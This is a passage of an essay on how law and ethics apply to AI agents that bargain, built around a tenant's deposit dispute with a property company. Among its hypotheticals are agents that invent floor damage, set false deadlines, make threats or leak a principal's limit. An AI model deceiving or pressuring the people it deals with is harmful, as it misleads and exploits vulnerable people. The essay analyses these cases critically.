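English law has a similar test. A court will set a contract aside if illegitimate pressure led someone to sign it and they had no alternative, as Esly (2021) explains in *When the Law Says it is Fine to be a Fool*. Pressure can be illegitimate even if the threatened act is lawful, as when a blackmailer threatens to report a real crime. vLex's *The Final Word On Lawful Act Duress?* quotes the judge Lord Scarman, who concluded that in such cases a person has to justify the demand, not the threat.

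In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered how far this idea extends. Times Travel was a small family business that depended almost entirely on selling the airline's tickets. Many ticket agents were claiming unpaid commission from the airline. In 2012 the airline lawfully ended its agency contracts and offered Times Travel a new one that required it to give up its claims. Times Travel signed, then sued two years later. The High Court found duress, but the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court sided with the airline, which had genuinely believed it didn't owe the money.

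The UK Supreme Court confirmed that lawful threats can amount to duress but named only two situations where this might apply, according to Travers Smith's *Lawful Act Economic Duress*. In one, a person exploits knowledge of a crime by the other party or a close relative. In the other, someone facing a claim uses illegitimate means to make the claimant vulnerable, then gets the claimant to waive it. In England, a company that honestly believes a tenant owes it money can therefore put a lot of lawful pressure on her.

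### Undue influence and unconscionability

In contract law, *undue influence* usually means abusing someone's trust or dependence. English courts presume that a client trusts a solicitor, for example, and will closely examine a gift from the client to the solicitor. A tenant seldom trusts her landlord in this way. An AI agent that offered to "help you get the best result" and then bargained against her might come closer to undue influence, though no leading case settles this.

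Some American courts also apply the doctrine to high-pressure persuasion. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), police had arrested and questioned a teacher, and he hadn't slept for about 40 hours when officials came to his home and told him to resign at once or face dismissal and publicity. A California court held that he could sue to cancel his resignation. The warning signs it listed include an unusual time or place, an insistence on finishing immediately, several persuaders acting together and no time to get advice. An agent that phones at 11 p.m. about an offer that ends at midnight shows at least two of these, but the doctrine applies only if the person is also unusually susceptible to pressure at the time.

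To find a contract *unconscionable*, American courts generally look for both a lack of meaningful choice and terms that unreasonably favor the stronger side. According to the Restatement's official comments, unequal bargaining power isn't enough by itself.

The Canadian case *Uber v Heller* shows what can be enough. David Heller delivered food for UberEats in Toronto and earned about C$400 to C$600 a week. He wanted to bring a class action claiming that drivers were employees entitled to the minimum wage and paid vacation. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2020) explains that to become a driver, he had clicked to accept a long standard contract that he could not negotiate. The contract required every dispute to go to mediation and arbitration in the Netherlands. Starting that process cost about US$14,500, close to his annual income.

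The court first had to decide whether it could consider Heller's objection. Arbitrators normally rule on whether an arbitration clause is valid, but he couldn't get a ruling without paying the fee he was objecting to. According to Goodmans' *Supreme Court Expands Unconscionability Doctrine To Invalidate Uber's Arbitration Clause*, the majority held that a court should step in when a person raises a genuine challenge that an arbitrator might never hear.

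The court then applied a two-part test for unconscionability: unequal bargaining power, and an improvident bargain, meaning one that is very unfair to the weaker party. Heller had no power to negotiate and far less expertise than a multinational company. The contract didn't include the arbitration body's rules, so he couldn't have learned the price of arbitration from it, as Law360 Canada's *SCC Uber decision provides clear guidance on unconscionability* points out. The bargain was improvident because the fee was out of proportion to both his income and anything he was likely to win. The majority wrote, in a passage Siskinds quotes, that unattainable arbitration "amounts to no dispute resolution mechanism at all". Eight of the nine judges refused to enforce the clause, one of them for different reasons.

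According to Dickinson Wright's *Implications of Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller*, the majority also held that the weaker party doesn't have to prove that the stronger party knew about the weakness. This could matter a great deal with AI agents, because an agent can get a grossly unfair settlement from a desperate person before anyone at the company has heard of that person.

American law protects people less from the cost of preparing a case than from high filing fees. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), a restaurant and other merchants argued that they couldn't afford to arbitrate one at a time. The expert evidence could have cost more than $1 million, while no merchant could win more than $38,549. The US Supreme Court still enforced the contract's ban on group claims, but it suggested that a court might refuse to enforce an arbitration clause if the filing fees were too high.

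### Good faith before and after signing

Section 205 of the Restatement adds a duty of good faith to every contract, but the duty covers performance and enforcement, not negotiation. English law doesn't impose a general duty to negotiate in good faith, which Lord Ackner called "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties" in *Walford v Miles* (1992). English courts don't recognize a general duty of good faith in performance either, although they have implied one in some long-term contracts that depend on cooperation.

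One reason for the division is that negotiators have to be free to walk away, hold out and pursue their own interests. After signing, each side depends on the other and can no longer leave freely, so exploiting that dependence is harder to defend.

The deposit dispute arises under a signed lease, which helps the American tenant. According to the official comments on section 205, the duty of good faith extends to settling claims under a contract. A party violates it by inventing a dispute or by arguing for an interpretation it doesn't believe. For the same reason, many states let customers sue an insurer that delays or denies a claim without a reasonable basis. A supplier negotiating its first contract with a buyer's AI agent has no such protection.

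German law imposes duties as soon as negotiations begin. Under sections 311 and 241 of the Civil Code, each party must consider the other's rights and interests, and a party that breaches this duty may owe damages. For example, a company might have to pay if it led someone to believe that a contract was certain and then broke off the talks without good reason. A company can still bargain hard and refuse concessions.

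German courts examine unequal bargains more readily than English courts do. Section 138 of the Civil Code voids a deal in which one side exploits the other's predicament, inexperience or weakness of will to get something clearly out of proportion to what it gives. In 1993 the Federal Constitutional Court considered the case of a 21-year-old woman who earned 1,150 marks a month and had guaranteed her father's debts up to 100,000 marks. It ruled that civil courts must intervene when a structural imbalance of power has produced an unusually burdensome contract. German law comes closer than English law to treating inequality itself as a problem, but the terms still have to be extreme.

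### When pressure becomes an aggressive practice

Consumer law doesn't require the tenant to prove that the whole contract is invalid. Under Article 8 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is aggressive if harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly impairs an average consumer's freedom of choice and is likely to change their decision. Such decisions include whether to use a right under an existing contract.

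The directive defines undue influence much more broadly than contract law does, as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The company can meet this definition even if the tenant doesn't trust it and it never threatens her with force. But it doesn't meet the definition just by having power over her, or by applying pressure that leaves her able to make an informed decision.

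Article 9 lists what a court should consider, including the timing and persistence of the practice, threatening language, and threats of action that the company can't legally take. Another factor is whether the company knowingly exploits a serious misfortune that impairs the consumer's judgment. A company whose agent estimates what each debtor can afford would struggle to deny knowing about their difficulties.

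The last factor covers onerous or disproportionate obstacles for people who want to use their contractual rights, which is close to a description of attrition. The directive also bans some practices in all circumstances. Insurers may not discourage claims by demanding irrelevant documents or systematically ignoring letters. Nobody may make persistent, unwanted sales calls, though the law may allow calls to enforce a debt.

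The UK replaced its version of these rules with the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. Section 228 keeps harassment, coercion and undue influence as the three forms of aggressive practice and requires courts to consider whether the practice exploits a consumer's vulnerability. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's consumer regulator, can now fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first.

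In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A small loss can count as substantial if many people suffer it. In 2024 the landlord Invitation Homes agreed to pay $48 million to settle FTC charges that included wrongly withholding tenants' deposits. Individuals can't sue under this federal test, but state consumer laws often let them bring similar claims.

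Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation F, a debt collector is presumed to break the law if it calls more than seven times in seven days about one debt, or calls again within seven days of a conversation about that debt. Nutun's agent in South Africa averaged about five calls per account a week, which would be within the first limit. The Chinese lender's AI called nearly twice a day, which would be about double that limit.

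The limit has large gaps. It doesn't count emails or texts, though debtors can tell a collector to stop using either, and can end nearly all contact by asking in writing. It also generally doesn't cover companies that collect their own debts, so it would apply to a debt collector hired by the property company but not to the property company itself.

### Rules written for AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, bans the use of AI systems that deliberately manipulate or deceive people into making decisions they otherwise wouldn't have made, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit a person's age, disability or specific social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behavior and does similar harm.

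An agent that looked for tenants who couldn't pay next month's rent and frightened them into giving up their deposits might break the second rule. A patient agent that treats everyone alike probably wouldn't break it, even though its patience hurts poor tenants most. The European Commission has said that ordinary lawful commercial practices fall outside the ban.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. The EU's 2026 amendments, the Digital Omnibus, mainly changed the timetable for high-risk systems, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026). The high-risk rules can cover software that assesses creditworthiness, but they don't cover bargaining agents in general. Since 2019, a narrower California law has forbidden using a bot online to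 mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something.

Disclosing that an agent is an AI could slightly weaken the company's position, since people in Godazgar and colleagues' experiment made lower offers to players labelled AI. But the label doesn't reveal how long the agent can keep bargaining or the most it may offer.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on November 11, would turn the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. It would keep the rules on aggressive practices and add rules for digital markets. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text before it becomes law. Most of it would apply 12 months after it enters into force, and *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026) cites a timetable under which it would be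 fully binding by 2030.

Its main rules on agents cover software that makes contracts for consumers. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 lets a person choose whether to confirm every contract, only certain ones or none. The tenant could, for example, make her agent ask her before accepting less than $700. If her agent's provider received a commission from landlords, the agent would have to tell her and get her approval whatever setting she had chosen. These rules would protect her if her own agent acted against her interests, but they wouldn't limit how long the company's agent could hold out.

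Two other changes could affect the company's agent. The proposal recognizes that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make someone vulnerable. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome this but leave the rules on AI agents for later assessment. Article 13 would ban harmful personalized pricing if a company knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is vulnerable, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It is unclear whether a settlement offer based on the tenant's savings counts as a "price".

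### Who is responsible for what an agent does

A company that uses an AI agent is legally responsible for what the agent does in nearly every case. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they answer for an AI agent as they would for an employee, even if another firm designed or supplied it. The regulator also asks them to test agents before using them, have people check the agents' work and fix problems quickly, especially when an agent deals with many people or vulnerable customers. The guidance isn't legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes, but businesses must still follow the consumer law behind it.

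In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, and software isn't a person. Desai and Riedl (2026) therefore advise against applying the law of human agents directly to software in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. They suggest using it to identify problems, such as an agent that exceeds its authority or has a conflict of interest, and preventing many of them through software design.

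Nearly every US state has adopted a law under which automated systems can form a contract even if no human reviews the deal. For an ordinary settlement, it is therefore too strong to say, as Anthropic did after *Project Deal*, that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet" (reported in Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*). If the property company's agent offers the tenant $700 and she accepts, the company will usually owe her $700. It can withdraw the offer before she accepts, and it may escape the deal if she should have realized that the offer was a mistake, for example if the agent offered $70,000.

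The same principle applies to the tenant's own agent. In August 2026, a US appeals court considered Perplexity's Comet, an AI agent that shops on Amazon for its users. According to Legal 500, the court held on the evidence before it that, under federal computer-crime law, the user directing the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems. A tenant whose agent invents a job offer in another city to speed up the talks could similarly have to answer for the lie.

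Proving intent is harder. A threat to sue is improper under section 176 if the company makes it in bad faith, but if the agent invents the floor damage and nobody at the company knows, it isn't clear whose state of mind a court should examine. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer of a trading system knew when he wrote it. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but a language model can make a threat that nobody planned. Consumer law avoids much of this problem because it mostly depends on how a practice affects consumers.

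### The deposit case under these rules

The property company can try to win by wearing the tenant down, escalating the dispute or making a threatening final offer. In each case, whether it breaks the law depends more on what it believes and what it makes the tenant do than on how strong it is.

| Company's strategy | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attrition | Demanding irrelevant documents, ignoring her letters or disputing money it knows it owes | Repeating an honest refusal until her $400 runs out |
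| Escalation | Charging an arbitration fee she could never pay or filing a lawsuit it knows is baseless | Hiring better lawyers and experts than she can afford |
| Threatening final offer | Threatening to bill her for damage it knows she didn't cause | Making a low final offer or warning her of an honest claim |

Suppose the agent writes every Monday to offer $300 and ask for another document, and the tenant accepts in week ten. She would have trouble proving duress in the United States or England, because the company never threatened her and she could have gone to small-claims court. In Canada she could argue that $300 for a $1,200 claim was an improvident bargain, but she would also have to show that she couldn't protect her own interests.

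In the EU or the UK, she has a better argument if the documents the agent requested were pointless, because disproportionate obstacles are evidence of an aggressive practice. That argument is weak if the agent asks for nothing and politely repeats an honest refusal that takes her only a minute to read each time. She can still run out of money if pursuing the claim costs her $40 a week.

The rules for deposits may help her more. In California, the company would have 21 days after she moved out to return the deposit or explain its deductions. A court could add up to twice the deposit as a penalty for bad faith, for a total of up to $3,600, and she wouldn't need to prove that anybody pressured her.

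The company might escalate the dispute. A lease term requiring her to pay $14,500 to start arbitration would probably be unenforceable in Canada. In the UK, an arbitration clause doesn't bind a consumer with a claim of £5,000 or less, whatever the fee. If the company sues over floors it knows she didn't damage, she may have a claim for abuse of the courts, but she would need more money to pursue it. The law does little to stop a company from spending $10,000 on a surveyor and a good lawyer to defend a position it believes in. American courts are especially cautious about restricting litigation, because the Constitution protects the right to bring a lawsuit unless it is a sham.

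In the third version, the company offers her $400 until midnight and threatens to bill her for the floors and send the bill to a debt collector if she doesn't accept by then. If the company knows the floors were fine, this version is the easiest of the three to challenge. The threat is probably improper under section 176, and in the EU and the UK it could count as an aggressive practice. A debt collector who repeated it would violate a US law that bars collectors from threatening action they can't legally take or don't intend to take, such as a lawsuit they would never file.

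Changing one fact can make the message lawful. If the tenant did scratch the floors, the company may warn her that it will claim the cost of repairs. If the company honestly but mistakenly believes she did, an English court would probably follow *Times Travel* and find no duress. Without the bill, the message is only a low offer with a deadline, though the deadline could still be misleading if the company plans to make the same offer on Wednesday.

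Philosophers disagree about whether to judge a threat by what usually happens or by what ought to happen. These rules mostly use the second approach, so the tenant often has to prove that the company owes her the money before she can show that it pressured her improperly.

### Whether existing law is enough

The CMA says businesses already know the standard, because it doesn't change when software replaces an employee. Desai and Riedl similarly think that existing technical and legal controls can cope if developers keep improving them. Before the Commission published its proposal, an article summarized in PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) pointed out that existing EU laws already partly covered many of the practices the proposal was meant to address. The directive's factors include persistence and obstruction, neither of which has to come from a person.

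AI agents could also make the law easier to enforce. A clerk who wears tenants down may leave only a few letters as evidence, while an agent produces a record of every conversation. The agent's instructions may also state the company's policy in plain words. If a regulator finds the instruction "request another document after each reply," the company will have trouble claiming that the repeated requests were an oversight.

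The opposing argument is that this law works partly because paying people to persist is expensive. Regulation F permits seven unanswered calls a week, or 364 a year, but few collectors would have paid someone to make all of them over a $200 debt. With an AI agent, collectors can call every debtor as often as the limit allows.

Penalties also work poorly when most people don't use their rights. Suppose the company wrongly keeps $1,200 from each of 100 tenants, and any tenant who sues wins $3,600. If 11.5% of them sued, the rate at which people appealed Medicare Advantage denials, the company would keep about $106,000 from those who gave up and pay the others about $28,000 on top of the money it owed them, leaving it about $79,000 ahead before legal costs. The policy would stay profitable until a third of the tenants sued. A regulator's fine could change this, but only if the regulator noticed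 the pattern.

Supporters of reform want the law to address the inequality more directly. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, argued in *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) that digitalization widens gaps in bargaining power. DSA Observatory (2026) proposed that exploiting a consumer's digital weakness should itself breach the professional care a business owes. A regulator could then challenge a company's whole strategy even if each message was polite. After the Commission published its draft, Domínguez de Olazábal objected in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the draft still left too much work to users.

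A general ban on exploiting inequality would be hard to apply, since almost every company can hold out longer than its customers. If the ban made a company liable whenever it outlasted a tenant, the company could never safely defend an honest claim. Narrower rules avoid this problem. California's 21-day deadline applies no matter how many messages the company sends or how little they cost. Regulators could set similar deadlines for refunds and insurance claims, or limit how often a company may ask for more documents.

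Small businesses would still have little protection from consumer law, even though buyers' agents now negotiate with thousands of them. Times Travel had far less power than the airline it depended on for nearly all its income. Because it was a business, it had to rely mainly on the law of duress, and it lost.

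## What an agent owes the person it bargains with

In most places, the law would let the property company's agent repeat an honest refusal every Monday until the tenant's $400 ran out. That doesn't settle whether the company should do this, or whether an AI developer should build an agent that will. Philosophers have debated similar cases as exploitation. Lawyers and brokers, who bargain for other people, have had to write down what they owe the person on the other side.

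### Unfair deals that help both sides

Alan Wertheimer's account of coercion depends on what a person has a right to expect. His book *Exploitation* (1996) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone. Many victims end up worse off, but Wertheimer was most interested in uncoerced deals where both sides gain and know what they are agreeing to.

An English court decided such a case in 1903. The *Port Caledonia* was drifting toward another ship in bad weather, and a tug's master demanded "£1,000 or no rope". The ship's captain agreed. Paying was far better for him than a collision, but the court cut the price to £200.

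Wertheimer judges the fairness of a price by comparing it with what informed buyers and sellers would agree on in a competitive market, not by who gains more. The captain gained more than the tug's master because he saved a ship, but nobody could have charged £1,000 if ten tugs had been competing for the job.

The tenant has no market price to compare an offer with, since only one company can agree to return her deposit. The nearest equivalent may be what two well-informed parties would settle for if neither was running out of money. If a court would probably award her $800, a fair settlement by this standard would be near $800. A settlement of $109, which Rubinstein's model predicts, would exploit her even though she prefers it to nothing.

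Matt Zwolinski raised a well-known objection in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008). Most people don't drive to a town hit by a hurricane to sell generators, and nobody blames them. Someone who does, and charges a very high price, still helps the buyers more than the people who stayed home did. If staying home isn't wrong, it is hard to see how selling at that price could be worse.

The philosopher Joe Horton gives a case where this reasoning fails. Two children are about to be crushed in a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but you will lose your arms either way. Doing nothing is permissible because the sacrifice is so large. Saving only one child is wrong, although it is better for that child than doing nothing and no worse for the other. So an act can be wrong even if it improves on a permissible alternative. The comparison with prices is imperfect, because saving the second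 child requires no further sacrifice, whereas lowering a price costs the seller money.

The deposit case has a simpler answer, because Zwolinski's objection assumes that the stronger side could permissibly have declined to deal. A company that owes a tenant money may not decline, and neither may an insurer facing a valid claim. Although the tenant is better off with a third of what she is owed than with nothing, the company was never entitled to pay her nothing.

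The objection has more force when nobody owes anything, as when an agent offers a departing subscriber a small discount. Small suppliers are a mixed case. Pactum's agents contact suppliers that buyers had never had the staff to negotiate with. Many of those suppliers were already selling to the buyer at the old price, so a demand for a 2% discount can leave them worse off than no contact would, even though the chance to negotiate sounds like a benefit.

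Wertheimer also distinguished whether a deal is wrong from whether anyone should forbid it. If a rule made buying from small suppliers too expensive, buyers might stop, which could hurt the suppliers more than the discount did.

### Strength and fairness

In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite published a lecture that used bargaining theory to find a fair division. In his example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet in neighboring apartments, at the same hour each evening. They would like to share the evenings. Matthew would rather have both of them playing at once than silence, and Luke would rather have silence. Braithwaite gave Matthew 27 evenings out of every 43 and Luke 16, because a breakdown in talks would hurt Matthew less. A property company does better than a tenant for the same reason.

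John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage" isn't a conception of justice. Principles of justice have to rank people's claims by something other than their power to intimidate, so how well Matthew tolerates noise has nothing to do with how many evenings he deserves.

Most economists could accept this, because they use these models to predict what selfish people will agree to. The tenant's $109 shows the problem with treating that prediction as a judgment of what is fair. If she could wait as comfortably as the company, the same formula would give her about $600, even though the lease, the floors and the cleaning would be the same.

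Some philosophers, such as David Gauthier in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), do try to derive morality from bargaining. But Gauthier requires the parties to start from positions that neither has improved by making the other worse off. That would rule out a threat to bill the tenant for floors she didn't damage, but it wouldn't clearly rule out patience, which the company has without doing anything to her.

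An agent should be careful how it describes an offer, because consumers in Shen and Jin's experiment already deferred to an algorithm's price. If it calls $109 a "calculated fair value", it presents a number that reflects the tenant's weak bargaining position as if it were what she is entitled to.

### The duties of lawyers and brokers

Lawyers must take their client's side, but they also have duties to the other party. The American Bar Association sets out both in its Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which nearly every US state has adopted in some form.

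Under Rule 4.1, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to the other side. The official comments allow a good deal of bluffing, because they don't normally treat statements about a price or an acceptable settlement as statements of fact. The company's lawyer could tell the tenant that $400 is the most the company will pay even if the real limit is $700, but not that an inspector had found scratches when no inspector had come.

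Under Rule 4.3, a lawyer dealing with someone who has no lawyer may not pretend to be neutral and must correct her if she seems to misunderstand his role. If her interests might conflict with his client's, the only legal advice he may give her is to get a lawyer. He can still negotiate a settlement with her. If this rule applied to AI agents, an agent would break it by introducing itself as "your deposit assistant" and again by telling her that she would lose in court.

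Rule 4.4 comes closest to addressing attrition. It forbids tactics that have no substantial purpose except to embarrass, delay or burden someone. This covers only the worst conduct, since a lawyer could point to some other purpose for nearly any document request. The comments on Rule 3.2, which concerns litigation, are stricter because they don't count profiting from an otherwise improper delay as a legitimate interest of the client. A company that earned 20 cents a week by stalling a lawsuit couldn't use those earnings to justify the delay.

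These rules don't bind the company's agent directly, because they apply only to lawyers. A lawyer who used the agent would have to supervise it, but most companies don't have lawyers run their customer service.

Brokers' duties mostly protect their clients. US securities brokers must use reasonable diligence to get a customer the best price available. The National Association of Realtors' code of ethics also puts the client first, but it requires members to treat everyone in a transaction honestly. A seller's broker can therefore push for a high price but shouldn't invent a rival bidder.

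### What AI developers ask of their models

Under *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its model Claude should think and behave, Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Anthropic also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect other people.

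Claude's honesty standard is stricter than the lawyers' rule. Anthropic wants Claude to basically never lie to anyone it deals with, and the constitution has no general exception for bluffing about a settlement. A Claude agent could decline to tell the tenant how much the company would pay, but it shouldn't tell her the limit is $400 if it is $700.

How much more she can expect may depend on how the company communicates with her. If she types into a chat window on its website, Anthropic treats her as a user, even though the agent is bargaining against her. Claude should then not manipulate her against her interests, for instance with threats or false urgency, even if the company tells it to. If the agent emails her instead, she is an outsider, and it owes her only the more general honesty and consideration. But a false midnight deadline seems just as wrong in an email as in a chat window.

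OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of "those affected" and following relevant professional norms.

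The tenant is among those affected. If an agent that negotiates settlements should also follow the norms of people who do that work, something like Rules 4.1 and 4.4 might apply to it after all. Those norms may be broader than the aim in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) of preventing serious harm to users or others, since a poor settlement over $1,200 would rarely count as serious harm.

However, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do in hard cases. An agent that politely and honestly outlasts a tenant would be a good hard case, because faithfulness to the company's intent conflicts with care for the tenant.

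These documents describe intended behavior. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec is partly a target and doesn't claim that OpenAI's models already follow it perfectly.

Most of the practical work so far has focused on the person who uses the agent, as Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) shows. Its principles are human control, alignment with human values, security, transparency and privacy. In one of its examples, Claude submits receipts from a business trip and pauses when a hotel bill exceeds the limit. The examples all concern the user, and none involves a person on the other side of a deal.

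In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how AI agents should negotiate for people. Loupia (2026) writes in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that the company wanted to learn how lawyers defend a client without crushing the other side. According to 凤凰网, a person familiar with the work told the newspaper that Anthropic was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other. Anthropic declined to comment.

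The reported questions included how often an agent should check with its principal and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Colliander adds that Anthropic had considered asking users to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that confirms the agent's task and the rules it will follow. If a company signed one, it would know in advance which tactics its agent would refuse.

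In *Project Swap*, its experiment with trading books, Anthropic suggested that agents might need licensing exams like those for brokers and financial advisers. According to Colliander, the researchers also proposed testing whether an agent has understood its client. Both ideas would help the tenant choose an agent of her own, but an agent could pass both and still wear down everyone it bargained against.

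### Loyalty to the person who uses the agent

The tenant's own agent would protect her only if it were on her side. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that conversational AI currently has no fiduciary duty, the duty of someone like a lawyer or trustee to put another person's interests first. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, argue that US law should impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy consumer agents. The duty couldn't fall on the software, which isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages.

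The proposal would require companies to disclose commercial relationships that could influence their agents, and would bar the agents from steering users toward the companies' own products or partners against the users' interests. Companies could use the data an agent collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user agreed to other uses. In certain high-stakes matters, such as financial services, the agent would need the user's consent before acting.

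The limit on data could matter most in the deposit case. Suppose the tenant tells her agent that she would accept $450 because her rent is due. If the agent's developer also sells software to landlords, that number would be worth more to the landlords than weeks of haggling. A disclosure in the terms of service wouldn't help much. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only for people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to turn to, and that users often can't see which options an agent rejected.

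They don't think private lawsuits would be enough to enforce the duty, because disloyalty is hard to notice and each person usually loses little. They also recommend reporting harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, still a discussion draft in August 2026, would have the commission register agent providers and would forbid an agent from benefiting its provider at the user's expense.

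This duty would not directly apply to the company's agent, because the proposal covers an agent only when it acts for a user with delegated authority, and the company's agent acts for the company.

Work on loyalty shows how researchers can measure a vague duty. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) scores agents that negotiate for individuals on specific events in their logs. An agent fails on loyalty if it accepts terms below its principal's limit and on confidentiality if it reveals that limit. The test also records whether the agent pursues other remedies when an institution stonewalls. It reports how often agents reach a deal but doesn't treat that rate as a measure of any duty, because no deal is sometimes the right result.

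### Five rules and how to test them

Researchers could check an agent's conduct toward the other side in the same way. The rules below are candidates, and their limits are only examples for a $1,200 dispute.

| Rule | Limit | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort in proportion to the sum at stake | The agent's demands take up at most 10% of the disputed sum, or six hours of the person's time at $20 an hour | Add up the time a typical person needs to answer each request in the log |
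| Limited contact | One message or call a week, and none after the person asks the agent to stop, except legal notices | Count the contacts in the log |
| No delay without a reason | One list of documents, then a decision within seven days of receiving them | Submit different versions of a document and see whether the decision changes |
| Honest deadlines and threats | No deadline the company wouldn't keep, and no threatened claim without evidence on file | Accept the offer one minute late, and inspect the file |
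| Access to a person | Someone with authority to settle replies within two working days | Have testers ask for a person and record the wait |

The dispute takes two hours of the tenant's time each week, worth $40 at $20 an hour. If she spends all of that time answering the agent, the company reaches the first limit after three weeks and has to decide with what it has. She would still have $280 of her $400. A limit on the company's own spending would not prevent attrition, because ten weeks of its agent's work costs only $10.

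Spending limits make more sense for lawyers and experts, but they shouldn't bind only one side. In the all-pay contest where the bigger spender always wins, a $120 limit on the company alone would make the tenant, with $400, the stronger party. Her expected gain would rise from zero to $1,080, whether or not she deserved the money. The company should at least be free to match what she spends.

The contact limit would do little for her, since a message every Monday complies with it. It would do more for the debtors Nutun's agent calls about 22 times a month, because they would get four or five calls instead.

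To test the rule on delay, testers could send the agent photographs of clean floors in half of the simulated disputes and damaged floors in the other half. If the offers were the same, the company had no reason to delay people by asking for photographs. Many companies could pass this test by writing better forms, which would be a good result.

The same rule could require the company to pay any part of the deposit that it doesn't dispute. Suppose cleaning and repainting couldn't possibly cost more than $700. The company would have to release $500 at once, which would double the tenant's savings to $1,000. In Nash's model, with the same logarithmic utility as before, they would then divide the other $700 where

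(700 − *x*) / (1,000 + *x*) = ln((1,000 + *x*)/1,000)

This gives her about $326, so she ends up with $826 instead of $503. The company would have to be honest about what it disputes, and a regulator could check that by comparing its early claims with its final repair bills.

A false deadline is easy to catch by accepting late, though a grace period would be fine if the agent mentioned it.

Threats are harder to test. Measuring how often the company carries out a threat after someone refuses isn't enough, because a company could improve its score by billing more people, and a reputation for following through would make its next threat more frightening. The table therefore also requires evidence. The company should have an inspection report and an estimate on file before it mentions the floors. It could still threaten tenants who really did damage their floors, and they would have more reason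 to believe the threat.

Talking to a person helps when the software has misunderstood something, but it may not give the tenant more bargaining power. In the bargaining model with weekly costs, the person's time wouldn't improve the tenant's terms much unless it cost the company more than about $40 a week, and a short call at the end would cost far less. A person may also be more persuasive than the software, as human callers were at the Chinese online lender. The tenant should therefore be able to ask for a person, but the company shouldn't be able to send one unless she asks.

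Some of these rules are easier to enforce with software than others. Anthropic uses the word *harness* for the instructions and guardrails that a model operates under. A harness can count messages and block a seventh hour of demands much more reliably than a model can, but deciding whether an inspection report supports a threat takes something closer to judgment.

Anthropic acknowledges that fixed rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but warns that the model may apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw. For example, a limit of one message a week could delay the agent in telling the tenant that her refund had gone to the wrong account. Anthropic therefore generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, except for a few high-stakes prohibitions. But a person in a dispute has a reason to prefer rules, because she can count messages herself but can't check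 whether an agent exercised good judgment.

### Does restraint betray the company?

A company that pays for an agent may feel cheated if the agent holds back. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives this complaint a legal basis by arguing that developers should train agents to be loyal to their principals except where that would break the law. An agent that puts its developer's idea of harmlessness above its principal's benefit falls short of the standard agency law sets for human agents.

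But human professionals don't owe their clients that much aggression. The comments on the American Bar Association's Rule 1.3, which requires diligence, state that a lawyer need not "press for every advantage that might be realized for a client" and that diligence doesn't require offensive tactics. Clients still get loyal lawyers under these rules, and a client who dislikes a lawyer's methods can hire another.

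Who chose the restraint also matters. If the property company's managers adopt the five rules, an agent that obeys them is following instructions. If the developer built the rules in and told the company beforehand, the company can look for a different product. The complaint is most convincing if the agent bargains more softly than the company believes. A signed mandate of the kind Anthropic reportedly considered would solve much of that problem.

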